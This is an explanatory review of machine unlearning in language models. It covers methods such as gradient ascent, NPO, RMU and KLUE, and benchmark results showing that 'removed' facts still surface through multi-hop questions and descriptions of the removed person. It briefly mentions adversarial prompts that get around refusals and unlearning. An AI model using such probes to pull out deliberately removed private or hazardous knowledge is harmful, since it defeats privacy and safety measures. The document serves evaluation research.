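# How language models go on using facts they were made to unlearn

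## What it means to unlearn a fact and still use it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that data is often a set of facts, such as someone's home address, the plot of a novel, or a step in culturing a dangerous virus. Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model to state the fact. But many answers depend on a fact without stating it. A model that no longer names the chief executive of Tesla may still answer correctly when asked where Tesla's chief executive was born, and it is hard to see how it could do so without the fact it was meant to unlearn.

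### How a model holds a fact

A language model predicts what comes next in a text by combining the text with a very large set of numbers, called weights. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer of the model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and the model uses the last layer's representation to compute a probability for every possible next token. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) point out in *Forget What Comes Next* that a model can reproduce a memorised passage only if its representation of the opening words carries information about the words that follow. The model acquires this information during training. Whenever it gives the real next token a low probability, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability.

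A language model uses the same weights for a huge number of facts, and one fact may reach the output by more than one route. There is no single entry for Tesla that an engineer could look up and delete. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the knowledge in these models distributed and redundant, and give this as one reason targeted removal is difficult.

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object so that they have something definite to remove. The standard example, from *Breaking Chains* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024), is (Tesla, chief executive, Elon Musk). *Breaking Chains* defines a model as possessing the fact if it predicts the object when given the subject and relation, for instance in the question "Who is the CEO of Tesla?" This definition is based on behaviour, so it leaves open where in the weights the fact is stored and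 whether some other question would elicit it.

### Why people want facts removed

Privacy motivated much of the early work on unlearning. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) cites the chatbot Iruda, whose makers faced a lawsuit in 2021 after it revealed people's real home addresses and bank account numbers. European and Californian privacy laws give people a right to have their personal data deleted, and researchers commonly take that right to cover data inside a model. Copyright is a second motive. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

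Whether a model can still use an unlearned fact matters more when the fact is dangerous. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose removing knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks from models before companies release them to the public. Companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusal. They argue that an unlearned model is safer because it lacks the knowledge even when such a prompt succeeds. This argument holds only if the knowledge is really gone. If the model can still use it to answer other questions, unlearning may be closer to refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model.

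### The retrained reference

The obvious way to make a model forget is to throw it away and train a new one without the offending data. Call the full training data $D$ and the part to remove the forget set $F$; what is left, $D \setminus F$, is the retain set. A model trained from scratch on $D \setminus F$ is the retrained reference, and unlearning is exact if

$$\mathrm{Unlearn}(\mathrm{Train}(D), F) \;\sim\; \mathrm{Train}(D \setminus F),$$

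where $\sim$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. The definition needs distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data give different weights. Xu and colleagues stress that agreement on a finite list of prompts falls short of this standard. In practice researchers settle for an approximate version, in which some measure of distance between the two sides stays below a tolerance.

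Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs far too much, so the retrained model mostly serves as an ideal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) still argue in *Position* that the word "unlearning" should apply only when the aim is to match a retrained model, and that blocking answers about a person or a topic should be called something else, such as suppression. Most papers use the word more loosely. Choi and colleagues, for example, compare their unlearned models with the original model and have no retrained one.

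### How the main methods work

The oldest unlearning method for language models, gradient ascent, reverses training. It changes the weights to lower the probability of the real next token in the forget set, which makes "Elon Musk" less likely after "The CEO of Tesla is". Jang and colleagues tried it on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters (weights) and found that it did little or no harm to general abilities, except when they removed many passages at once, which did substantial harm.

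Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, worked through a simple classifier and showed that an example the model has already unlearned goes on pushing the weights at full strength. In a language model the result is what they call catastrophic collapse, with output that turns to gibberish. Their own method, negative preference optimization or NPO, minimises

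$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a question and $y$ the unwanted answer; $\pi_\theta$ gives the answer's probability in the model being changed, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives its probability in the original, $r$ is the first probability divided by the second, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. Differentiating the formula shows that each example changes the weights as gradient ascent would, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$ and the factor is 1. With $\beta=1$, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely has a factor of about 0.02, so it hardly changes the model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

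In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) first train a model a little further on the unwanted material. The resulting change in the weights is called a task vector, and they subtract a multiple of it from the original model. With a vector made from toxic comments, they cut the share of toxic texts generated by GPT-2 Large from 4.8% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of fluency. But toxicity is a broad habit, so this result does not guarantee that the same subtraction can target a single fact.

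Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts a model's processing partway through its layers. Li and colleagues first published it under another name, in a form that pushed representations of hazardous text towards a novice's. The version now in use pushes them towards a fixed random vector at one chosen layer. Shkabrii and colleagues explain the effect with an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother developed games. If the text about both parents ends up at the same random point, the later layers cannot distinguish them, so the model must give the same answer for both.

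The forgetting part of these methods does nothing to protect the rest of the model, so researchers nearly always add a term for a retain set. The simplest version continues ordinary training on the retain set while applying gradient ascent to the forget set. Other versions, including RMU, keep the model's predictions or representations on retained text close to what they were before. Choi and colleagues tried to remove 523 facts from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gradient ascent alone cut accuracy on those facts from 99.2% to 12.1%, but accuracy on facts the model should have kept also fell, from 98.9% to 12.4%, so the model had collapsed. With a retain set, accuracy on the facts to keep was 92.5%, but the model still produced 66.8% of the facts to remove. A high score on indirect questions is less surprising when a model still answers two-thirds of the direct ones, so any experiment on indirect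 use also needs to report accuracy on direct questions.

### How a direct test works

A direct question, which many papers call "single-hop", asks for the removed fact itself in one step. For example, after unlearning, the tester asks the model who the CEO of Tesla is and measures the result in one of several ways. Choi and colleagues check whether the right name is the model's top prediction. They also report ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer that appears in the output in the right order. Testers treat a drop in the score as forgetting.

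Low scores can mislead, as Yoon and colleagues point out. A model that refuses every question scores zero, but a model that had never seen the data would still guess, and some of its guesses would be partly right. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never saw the data to be forgotten. Maini, Feng and colleagues invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each with the help of GPT-4, and trained models on all of them. Because the authors were invented, making the reference model took little compute: they trained the same starting model only on the authors to be kept. For each question, they compare the probability of several wrong answers (the author writes romance) with that of the right one (historical fiction), and a statistical test shows whether the unlearned model's ratios look like the reference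 model's. None of their four baseline methods passed when the task was to remove just two authors. When there were more authors to remove, the methods that scored well on forgetting left the model unusable.

TOFU is one of four benchmarks that researchers often use to study unlearning. *MUSE* (2024) uses books and news articles, with questions written so that only the passage to be forgotten contains the answer. *RWKU* (2024) has 200 famous people as its targets and 13,131 test items about them. The first version of WMDP, from Li and colleagues, had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security.

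These benchmarks use mostly direct questions, although more than half of RWKU's items are adversarial prompts meant to get around the unlearning. Shah and colleagues found no questions that chain several facts together in any of the four, but *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a limited number in TOFU. According to *ShadowBench* (2026), success on benchmarks for removing a person or thing is typically measured with questions that contain its name.

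### Four kinds of indirect use

Suppose a developer removes from a model only the fact that Elon Musk is Tesla's chief executive. The model should still be able to say that Tesla makes the Model S, that Musk comes from Pretoria and that he heads the rocket company SpaceX. The removed fact can still shape an answer in at least four ways.

A model can still use an unlearned fact as a middle step in answering another question. To answer "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" from separate facts, it has to connect Tesla to Musk and Musk to Pretoria. Questions that join two or more facts are called multi-hop, and Musk, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. The model can answer "Pretoria", which nobody asked to have removed, without mentioning Musk, so searching the output for his name would not reveal that it had used the unlearned fact. Choi and colleagues were the first to test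 unlearning with multi-hop questions.

A model can also use the removed fact to answer a question that describes the fact's subject instead of naming it. For example, the answer to "Who runs the company that makes the Model S?" is exactly what the developer removed. When a removal request covers a whole person, there are very many possible descriptions. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a model may decline to say who wrote *The Shining* but still name Stephen King when asked who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance.

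A third possibility is that the model deduces the unlearned fact from other facts it retains. For example, a model made to unlearn that Musk is the chief executive of Tesla may still retain that he is the chief executive of SpaceX and that the two companies have the same chief executive. The unlearned fact follows from these two. Such retained facts are called supporting facts, and deep unlearning is the attempt to remove enough of them that the unlearned fact can no longer be deduced.

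Finally, a model may use the fact as a premise in solving a problem. Imagine that Tesla plans to sell batteries to SpaceX and a user asks whether Tesla's directors should worry about a conflict of interest. A good answer depends on the fact that one man runs both companies, but it need not mention him, so a tester can't look for a particular word and has to judge whether the advice is sound. Yoon and colleagues discuss a related case, a model trained without permission on another model's written solutions to mathematics problems. They argue that checking whether the model still reproduces those solutions would miss what matters if the solutions have made it better at mathematics in general. Their example concerns a skill rather than a fact, but in both cases a tester can't detect what the model has retained by matching its output against a reference answer.

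How many of these uses should disappear is debatable. Choi and colleagues concede that facts are so interconnected that removing everything that depends on one of them could remove a lot of other knowledge. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. They think only a policy can settle this, because the instruction "forget this fact" does not specify how much else the model should forget.

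### Still stored, or worked out again

A model can give a correct indirect answer after unlearning in two ways. The weights may still hold the triple, with only the usual way of retrieving it blocked, which is called suppression. Or the triple may have been removed, and the model may have reconstructed it from other facts it holds. A developer facing suppression needs a better removal method. A better method would not prevent reconstruction, so the developer would have to remove further facts or accept the result.

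The retrained reference, a model trained without the Tesla triple but with both statements about SpaceX, could also arrive at Musk. An unlearned model that does the same matches the ideal. Yoon and colleagues similarly say that when retained data contains a duplicate or paraphrase of the deleted information, both the retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to answer from it. This will not satisfy someone who wanted the information to become unavailable, because non-disclosure is a stronger demand than deleting particular data.

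A right answer to the birthplace question is stronger evidence that the link from Tesla to Musk survives, because a model retrained without that link would have no obvious way to reach Pretoria. It isn't proof, since newspapers print phrases like "Tesla's Pretoria-born boss", and a model may have learned from them to associate the company directly with the city. Researchers call this a shortcut. When the facts are about invented authors, researchers can retrain a model without the unlearned fact and see whether it gives the same answer. Nobody is likely to do this for Tesla and Musk, because they appear throughout the training data of every large model.

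## Questions in which the removed fact is a middle step

Researchers in knowledge editing, a neighbouring field, overwrite a fact in a trained model instead of removing it. They were the first to test a changed fact by asking about its consequences. If they change a model's answer for the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also give a new answer when asked who is married to the British prime minister. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that edited models usually fail to do this.

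### Edited facts and their consequences

Zhong and colleagues built their questions from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database of triples. In a chain

$$(s_1, r_1, o_1), \dots, (s_n, r_n, o_n), \qquad o_i = s_{i+1},$$

the object of each fact is the subject of the next. The question names $s_1$ and asks for $o_n$. (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) and (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson) give the question about the prime minister's wife. They used chains of two to four facts, kept only those in which GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, could recall every fact, and had ChatGPT write three questions for each. A model passes if it answers any one of the three. Before any editing GPT-J passed on only 40.5% of the chains, so a model can know every link and still fail to join them.

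Zhong and colleagues then changed one or more facts in each chain. With MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into several layers of the network, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the new facts but gave the new multi-hop answer only 7.0% of the time. That second figure was 7.4% with ROME, which changes a single layer, and rose to 19.9% when the model was prompted to write out its intermediate steps. The researchers concluded that these methods hard-code a new fact in one place without integrating it into the model's other knowledge.

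*DeepEdit* (2024) reports that in 998 of the 3,000 examples in MQuAKE's standard subset, an edit meant for another example made the labeled answer wrong. This matters only when one model receives all the edits together, so it doesn't affect the figures above, which come from editing for one example at a time. Zhong and colleagues have since repaired the subset.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested six kinds of consequence of an edit, two of which use the edited fact as a step in a chain of reasoning. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, the model should update its answers about the professions of Prince's siblings and about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, which Prince founded. They scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model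 had answered correctly before the edit. Average accuracy over the six kinds still ranged from 38% to 66%, and ROME on GPT-2 scored about 38% on each of the two chain tests.

Only some of these failures show the old fact surviving underneath the new one. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models, the model had given the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or produced something wrong or unrelated. A low score in an editing test may therefore only mean that the edit damaged the model. In an unlearning test, only the old answer counts as a leak, so the same damage would look like success. Editing research gave good reason to suspect that models would go on using removed facts as middle steps, but researchers still had to test this on unlearned models.

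### The first test on unlearned models

Choi and colleagues did this in *Breaking Chains*. They used MQuAKE's chains with the original facts instead of the edited ones. Their largest forget set has 1,046 direct questions, which cover a tenth of the single facts in the dataset, and 1,036 multi-hop questions. A multi-hop question belongs to the forget set if any fact in its chain does. These chains contain 2.3 facts on average, and usually one of them is to be removed. The researchers put every fact that occurs in more than two multi-hop questions into the retain set, so they never tried to remove the best-connected facts.

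They tried gradient ascent, NPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the right answer. They ran each method alone and then with retain training, minimising $\alpha\mathcal{L}_F + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{L}_R$, where $\mathcal{L}_F$ is the forgetting loss, $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the ordinary training loss on retained facts and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tolerated only a small weight on forgetting, $\alpha = 0.1$, while they used 0.4 for Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, a smaller model from Microsoft. The low weight largely explains why Llama still gave so many of the removed facts when asked directly. All the training used direct questions, and the multi-hop questions appeared only in the test.

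The main results come from removing 523 facts, half of the largest set. The table shows results for NPO with retain training, before and after unlearning. "Ranked first" is the percentage of questions for which the right answer was the model's top prediction. ROUGE-L scores the text the model wrote.

| Questions | Removed facts, ranked first | Removed facts, ROUGE-L | Retained facts, ranked first | Retained facts, ROUGE-L |
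|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct | 99.2 → 66.8 | 58.1 → 51.2 | 98.9 → 94.4 | 60.0 → 74.0 |
| Llama, multi-hop | 98.1 → 90.0 | 29.2 → 29.1 | 98.3 → 95.4 | 28.0 → 34.5 |
| Phi, direct | 89.1 → 36.6 | 80.4 → 39.3 | 87.7 → 73.3 | 81.2 → 58.2 |
| Phi, multi-hop | 81.4 → 88.5 | 52.6 → 26.9 | 81.5 → 90.2 | 53.8 → 31.9 |

After unlearning, Llama lost about a third of the direct answers, but its multi-hop accuracy fell by only 8 points. If losing the removed fact broke every chain that depended on it, multi-hop accuracy should have dropped to roughly 66%. By the same reasoning, Phi's should have dropped to about 33%, but it was 88.5%. Gradient ascent and DPO gave similar results once Choi and colleagues added retain training, with multi-hop accuracy on removed facts between 80.9% and 91.1% on the two models.

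### How far the result holds up

Phi's accuracy on multi-hop questions involving removed facts rose after unlearning, but its accuracy on retained multi-hop questions rose slightly more, from 81.5% to 90.2%. Choi and colleagues suspect that Phi had seen too little of this kind of data before, and that the retain training made up for it. The rise on removed facts therefore came from a general improvement on multi-hop questions, not from unlearning strengthening those facts. Unlearning itself hardly affected Phi's ability to answer questions that depended on them.

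A more serious difficulty is that a model can rank the right answer first without giving it. Before unlearning, Llama ranked the right answer first on 98.1% of the multi-hop questions, but its ROUGE-L score on them was only 29.2, so it clearly didn't write out the right answer to 98% of them. On Phi the two measures even moved in opposite directions. The most extreme case was DPO with retain training, after which Phi ranked the right answer first on 91.1% of multi-hop questions about removed facts but had a ROUGE-L score of 6.7. Someone who can only read Phi's replies would recover far fewer than 91.1% of these answers, though someone with access to its probabilities might recover most of them.

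In the written answers, unlearning still affects direct questions more than multi-hop ones, though the difference is smaller. Retain training and general damage affect all of a model's answers, so the removed facts need to be compared with the retained ones. Before unlearning, the ROUGE-L scores for the two sets were within two points on both models. After NPO with retain training, the removed facts scored about a third lower than the retained facts on direct questions and about a sixth lower on multi-hop questions, on both models. By this measure, unlearning did carry over to multi-hop questions, with about half the effect it had on direct ones.

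Without retain training, NPO caused Llama to collapse. Multi-hop accuracy fell to 21.8% on removed facts, but it also fell to 22.1% on retained questions, and every ROUGE-L score fell to zero. The low accuracy on removed facts is therefore not evidence that NPO stopped the leak.

Larger forget sets raise a milder version of the same problem. As the number of removed facts grew from 104 to 523 to 1,046, Llama's multi-hop accuracy on them fell from 92.3% to 90.0% to 79.6%. Its accuracy on retained multi-hop questions fell about as much, from 96.7% to 95.4% to 84.1%, so the gap stayed at around 5 points. Choi and colleagues attribute the drop to general forgetting.

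A right answer also doesn't prove that the model used the removed fact. Choi and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which continent the French rugby club Castres Olympique comes from, with the club's country as the middle step. The original Llama reasoned by way of the United Kingdom and the unlearned one by way of France, and both answered Europe. Another question asks for the occupation of the head of government of the City of Sydney. A model that had lost the mayor's name could still answer "politician". Shortcuts would also let a model answer correctly without the removed fact. Because they had no retrained reference model, Choi and colleagues could not tell how many of the answers needed that fact.

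Choi and colleagues also report a single average multi-hop score for two kinds of question. In the first kind, the removed fact comes early in the chain, and the model has to use it to reach an answer that nobody wanted to remove. In the second, the removed fact comes last, so the answer is the removed object itself and the rest of the chain only describes the subject. An example of the second kind is asking where Tesla's chief executive was born after removing Elon Musk's birthplace. In research on model editing, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates the two kinds, with 240 MQuAKE questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second.

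Finally, Llama still gave two-thirds of the removed facts when asked directly, so there was no reason to expect it to fail many of the multi-step questions that relied on them. This objection applies less to Phi, whose direct accuracy on removed facts fell to 36.6%.

### FaithUn

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FaithUn*, dealt with this last objection by running every method until the model did no better than guessing on the direct questions. They took facts about 200 famous people from Wikidata and had GPT-4o mini phrase the questions. The dataset has 664 direct questions, such as which country Tom Cruise is a citizen of, and 1,992 paraphrases of them. It also has 1,714 multi-hop questions, such as which continent Cruise's country is in, and the removed fact is always the first link. Another 4,671 questions, such as which country Andy Warhol was a citizen of, have the same answer as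 a direct question but are about someone else, and the model should still answer these.

Yang and colleagues call unlearning superficial if it forgets too little or too much. Let $T(q)$ be the triples behind a question $q$, and $T_F$ the triples behind all the questions to be forgotten. Unlearning is superficial if, for some other question that the model answered correctly before,

$$T(q)\cap T_F \neq \varnothing \ \text{and the model still answers } q, \quad\text{or}\quad T(q)\cap T_F = \varnothing \ \text{and it no longer does.}$$

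Taken literally, this criterion is very strict. The test is multiple choice with three options, so a model that had lost the fact completely would still get about a third of the questions right by chance, and a single lucky guess would be enough to class the method as superficial. In practice, the paper compares averages.

Their multi-hop score needs some unpacking. If $a_F$ is the accuracy on multi-hop questions that depend on removed facts and $a_T$ the accuracy on those that depend on other facts, the score is

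$$\mathrm{MA} = \frac{(100 - a_F) + a_T}{2} = 50 + \frac{a_T - a_F}{2}.$$

A score near 50 therefore means that unlearning has left almost no gap between the two, and doubling the distance from 50 gives the gap in percentage points. Google's Gemma-2 2B model scored 48.7 before unlearning. After Yang and colleagues removed 5% of the direct questions, or about 33 facts, it scored 49.5 with NPO, 53.1 with RMU and 53.2 with gradient ascent plus retain training. The largest of these gaps is about 6 points. On direct questions, the same gradient-ascent model had a gap of about 44 points, with 77.6% accuracy on other facts and about 33% on the removed ones.

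With gradient ascent plus retain training, the model's accuracy on paraphrased questions fell from 81.8% to 34.0%, close to chance. The forgetting extended to new wordings of a fact but barely to its consequences. This is better evidence than the Llama result in *Breaking Chains* because the model had stopped giving the facts directly, although 33 facts is a small sample.

Accuracy fell from 79.6% to 66.5% on questions that had the same answer as a removed fact but were about other people. When Yang and colleagues made the model forget that Khloé Kardashian was born in Los Angeles, for example, the probability it gave to Los Angeles as Jamie Grace's birthplace fell from 0.56 to 0.26. This suggests that the training had partly taught the model to avoid an answer whatever the question. Avoiding one answer does not affect a question with a different answer, even if that question depends on the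 removed fact. After the model had unlearned that Ellen DeGeneres is a citizen of the United States, the probability it gave to "United States dollar" as her country's currency moved only from 0.5756 to 0.5757.

Their own method, KLUE, tries to change only those neurons (single numbers in a layer's internal representation) that connect a particular question with its answer. They first multiply each neuron's value by the rate at which the probability of the answer $a$ changes with it, and take the highest result over the tokens of the question $q$. This gives a score $A_i(q,a)$ for neuron $i$. A neuron can score highly just because it makes the answer likelier after any question, so they pair the answer with $N$ randomly chosen questions $q'$ and subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the average score there:

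$$I_i = A_i(q,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{q'}\max\bigl(0,\,A_i(q',a)\bigr).$$

With $N=5$ and $\lambda=10$, they applied gradient ascent with retain training to only the top 5% of neurons in the feed-forward layers. In each round, they also skipped questions the model already got wrong.

KLUE raised the multi-hop score to 58.2 on Gemma-2 2B, a gap of 16 points, while accuracy on other facts fell only slightly, from 86.0% before unlearning to 83.0%. Without the subtraction, the multi-hop score was only 51.2, which supports the idea that avoiding an answer regardless of the question was part of the problem. On the DeGeneres question, KLUE lowered the probability of the right answer to 0.22, below the one-third expected from blind guessing, so the model may have learned to avoid this answer too.

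The improvement was uneven. The gap reached 21 points on Gemma-2 9B but was 8 points on Llama-3.2 3B, the same as for DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer. On chains of three facts, no method produced a gap, and KLUE's score of 49.7 equalled the original model's. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural wording of such questions, for example one about the highest point on the continent where Barack Obama holds citizenship. That doesn't fully explain the result, because losing the first link should break a chain of any length. The combined score also doesn't show whether the model could answer these longer questions before unlearning.

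### Later chain tests

Several benchmarks have since added multi-hop questions, though according to Qian and colleagues most of them use only chains. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions of up to three steps and scored forgetting from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. NPO scored 0.64 on direct questions and 0.41 on multi-hop ones, which fits the earlier results. Their own method, NEDS, which anchors neighbouring facts during unlearning, scored 1.00 on both. A few results reversed the usual order, most of them by a small margin. The clearest reversal came when Dahal and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank sentences instead of questions. The editing method AlphaEdit then scored 0.32 on direct items and 0.42 on multi-hop ones, so the chains leaked less than the facts themselves.

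## Questions that describe the removed person or thing without naming it

A user can ask about a removed person without naming them. For example, after a model has unlearned Stephen King, a user can still ask who wrote the book with Jack Torrance as its protagonist, and the right answer is the name the developer wanted to remove. The removed person can also be a step towards the answer. In another example from Shah and colleagues, the question is who is married to that book's author, and the model has to identify King before it can answer "Tabitha King".

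Descriptions are a likely weak point because developers usually train models to unlearn using text that contains the name. For *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu made models unlearn Elon Musk with 300 questions and answers that all named him. Such training can teach a model to fail whenever it reads "Elon Musk", but the model may still answer a question about the founder of the Boring Company, Musk's tunnelling firm.

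The developer can't remove everything that might occur in a description. In *RWKU*, a model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer say who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The benchmark also includes reverse queries, an early form of the description question, which give some information about a removed person and ask who it is. They were among the four most effective of its nine kinds of adversarial question at drawing unlearned knowledge out of Llama-3-8B.

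### Questions made from the model's own answers

A fixed list of questions can miss facts that a particular model has learned. Shah and colleagues therefore questioned each model before unlearning and built the test from its answers. They started from one name and generated questions about ten aspects of the person, including lesser-known facts and controversies. A language model then split the answers into triples, such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*).

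Each new name in these triples becomes a starting point for further questions. The search is breadth-first, so it covers everything directly connected to King before it moves on to the things connected to those. Left alone, the graph of facts would grow explosively, so each level may add only a fraction $\alpha$ as many nodes (people, things or ideas) as the level before:

$$b_i = b_0\,\alpha^i, \qquad N = b_0\,\frac{1-\alpha^{d+1}}{1-\alpha},$$

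where $b_i$ is the number of nodes at level $i$ and $N$ is the total down to level $d$. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the average graph for a person in RWKU had 57.6 nodes after one level, 103.7 after two and 140.5 after three. Building one took between 228 and 1,942 calls to a model, but the same graph serves for testing every unlearning method.

The model then cleans the graph by rating how relevant each triple is to the starting person, which removes generic nodes such as "books". It also judges whether two names belong to the same person, so that "Stephen Edwin King" and "Stephen King" become one node.

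Finally, paths through the graph become questions of one, two or three hops. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" takes one hop, and the question about Jack Torrance takes two. A three-hop version replaces Torrance's name with a description of his job, looking after the Overlook Hotel in winter. Shah and colleagues sampled 100 searches for each kind of question and kept only questions that the original model could answer. The graphs contained the facts behind 78% of RWKU's questions and 66% of TOFU's, although nobody had written any questions by hand.

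### More steps, more leaks

Shah and colleagues tried twelve methods of making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unlearn people from the RWKU benchmark. The table gives the percentage of questions the model still answered correctly after some of these methods, and the average for all twelve.

| Method | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Logit difference | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
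| Instruction in the prompt | 14.7 | 19.2 | 28.5 |
| NPO | 16.2 | 22.9 | 30.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| DPO | 22.1 | 30.9 | 34.6 |
| Task vector | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all twelve | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |

The unlearned models' accuracy rose with every extra hop for all twelve methods. The original model scored only 84.1% at three hops. It is not clear why, since the questions were chosen because it could answer them, so it should have scored 100%. Correcting for this makes the trend steeper, with the unlearned models keeping about 20% of the original model's accuracy at one hop, 28% at two and 40% at three.

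Two-hop questions leak more than direct ones, which is odd. A model that worked strictly link by link would need to know both that Jack Torrance is in *The Shining* and that King wrote it, so it should do worse on the two-hop question. Unlearning had also damaged the neighbouring facts needed for the first link. Accuracy on facts one step away from the removed ones, such as who the protagonist of *The Shining* is, fell from 98.9% to an average of 61.7%. If recalling one fact were independent of recalling the other, the model would get only about 12% of the two-hop questions right, less than half of the 27.0% it actually got.

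The models therefore probably reached many answers by another route. Jack Torrance and Stephen King appear together in many texts, and a model may have learned to associate the two directly. Shah and colleagues' own explanation concerns the layers of the network where the model works out each answer. For the developer, the explanation matters less than what the unlearning was meant to remove. If the aim was to remove only the link from Tesla to Musk, a correct answer that comes from a learned association between Tesla and Pretoria is not a leak. But the association between Torrance and King should have been removed if the aim was to remove King altogether.

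Changing the wording had smaller effects. Replacing the intermediate names in two-hop questions with aliases raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 29.4%, and accuracy rose for every method. Prompting the model to solve the question step by step barely changed the average, which was 26.9%.

The pattern held on other models and data. From one hop to three, average accuracy rose from 23.1% to 37.3% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, from 19.8% to 32.7% on IBM's Granite 3.2, and from 20.6% to 33.7% on Llama with TOFU's invented authors. On TOFU, accuracy with two versions of DPO was slightly higher at two hops than at three.

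The result for the Harry Potter books in MUSE is harder to interpret. The model trained with gradient ascent scored zero on both of MUSE's measures of what it remembers, but it still answered 9.2% of direct questions and 26.4% of three-hop ones. It also scored zero on MUSE's measure of usefulness, which normally means that a model has collapsed, but Shah and colleagues report 73.3% accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep. A collapsed model couldn't be that accurate, so the two sets of scores may come from different versions of the model.

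### What the multi-hop scores add

Shah and colleagues ranked the twelve methods by average accuracy over one, two and three hops and compared that ranking with one based on RWKU's own questions. The rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer who only wanted to pick the best method would have lost little by using RWKU's older questions.

The older questions didn't understate the total amount of remaining knowledge either, since RWKU's own score for it was higher than the multi-hop average for eleven of the twelve methods. The two are not strictly comparable, because RWKU scores the overlap in wording with a reference answer and includes fill-in-the-blank and adversarial questions. Still, the results show only that multi-hop questions draw out more of the removed knowledge than plain direct questions do, not necessarily more than a good set of adversarial ones.

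One of the best multi-hop averages came from putting an instruction before the question, telling the model that it no longer knows the person. Only the logit-difference method, which subtracts the output scores of an assistant model trained on the forget set, had a lower average. The instruction leaves every fact about King in the model's weights, so a low score on questions that describe the person can't by itself show that a fact is gone.

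The experiment also covered few people. Unlearning many targets at once tends to badly damage a model, so Shah and colleagues removed 1% of the targets in each run, or two people for RWKU, and averaged three runs. The methods were presumably all tested on the same six people at most, so their agreement is weaker evidence than twelve separate experiments would be. Judging by the examples, King is the answer to some of the three-hop questions and only an intermediate step in others, such as the one about his wife. Shah and colleagues did not compare their models with a retrained reference, although this would have taken little compute for TOFU, whose authors are invented.

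### Matching two descriptions of one person

*ShadowBench* keeps the name out of the answer as well as the question. Each item describes a person through one fact and asks which of four other facts is about the same person, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. For example, the question may describe someone who founded the space company Blue Origin in 2000, and the right option is the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. The obvious way to connect the two is through Jeff Bezos, but the model can answer by picking a letter, without writing his name.

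Maharjan and Liu took the facts from Wikipedia as of 1 January 2023. They checked by hand that each description fitted only one person. In a sample of ten people, this left about 2% of the original sentences. Any of a person's $N$ usable facts can serve as the description and any other as the answer, which gives $N(N-1)$ questions. The full set has 7,074 questions about 481 people in technology, tennis and acting. Half the questions are about the most popular tenth in each field, measured mainly by page views, and half are about the least popular tenth with a long enough article.

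Multiple-choice questions can be answered in many ways without any knowledge of the person, and Maharjan and Liu needed three versions of their test to remove the shortcuts they noticed. The first version removed only names, and models matched a "she" in the question with a "she" in an option. The second called everyone "the subject" and took the wrong options from people within 25 years of the right one, so that a model could not rule out a pioneer of the 1950s by the dates. Models then used terms such as "Best Actress" to eliminate the men, so the final version drew all four options from people of the same gender. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 57% on famous actors in the first version, 48% in the second and 44% in the third. Its score on technology hardly changed, so these shortcuts had mattered much less there.

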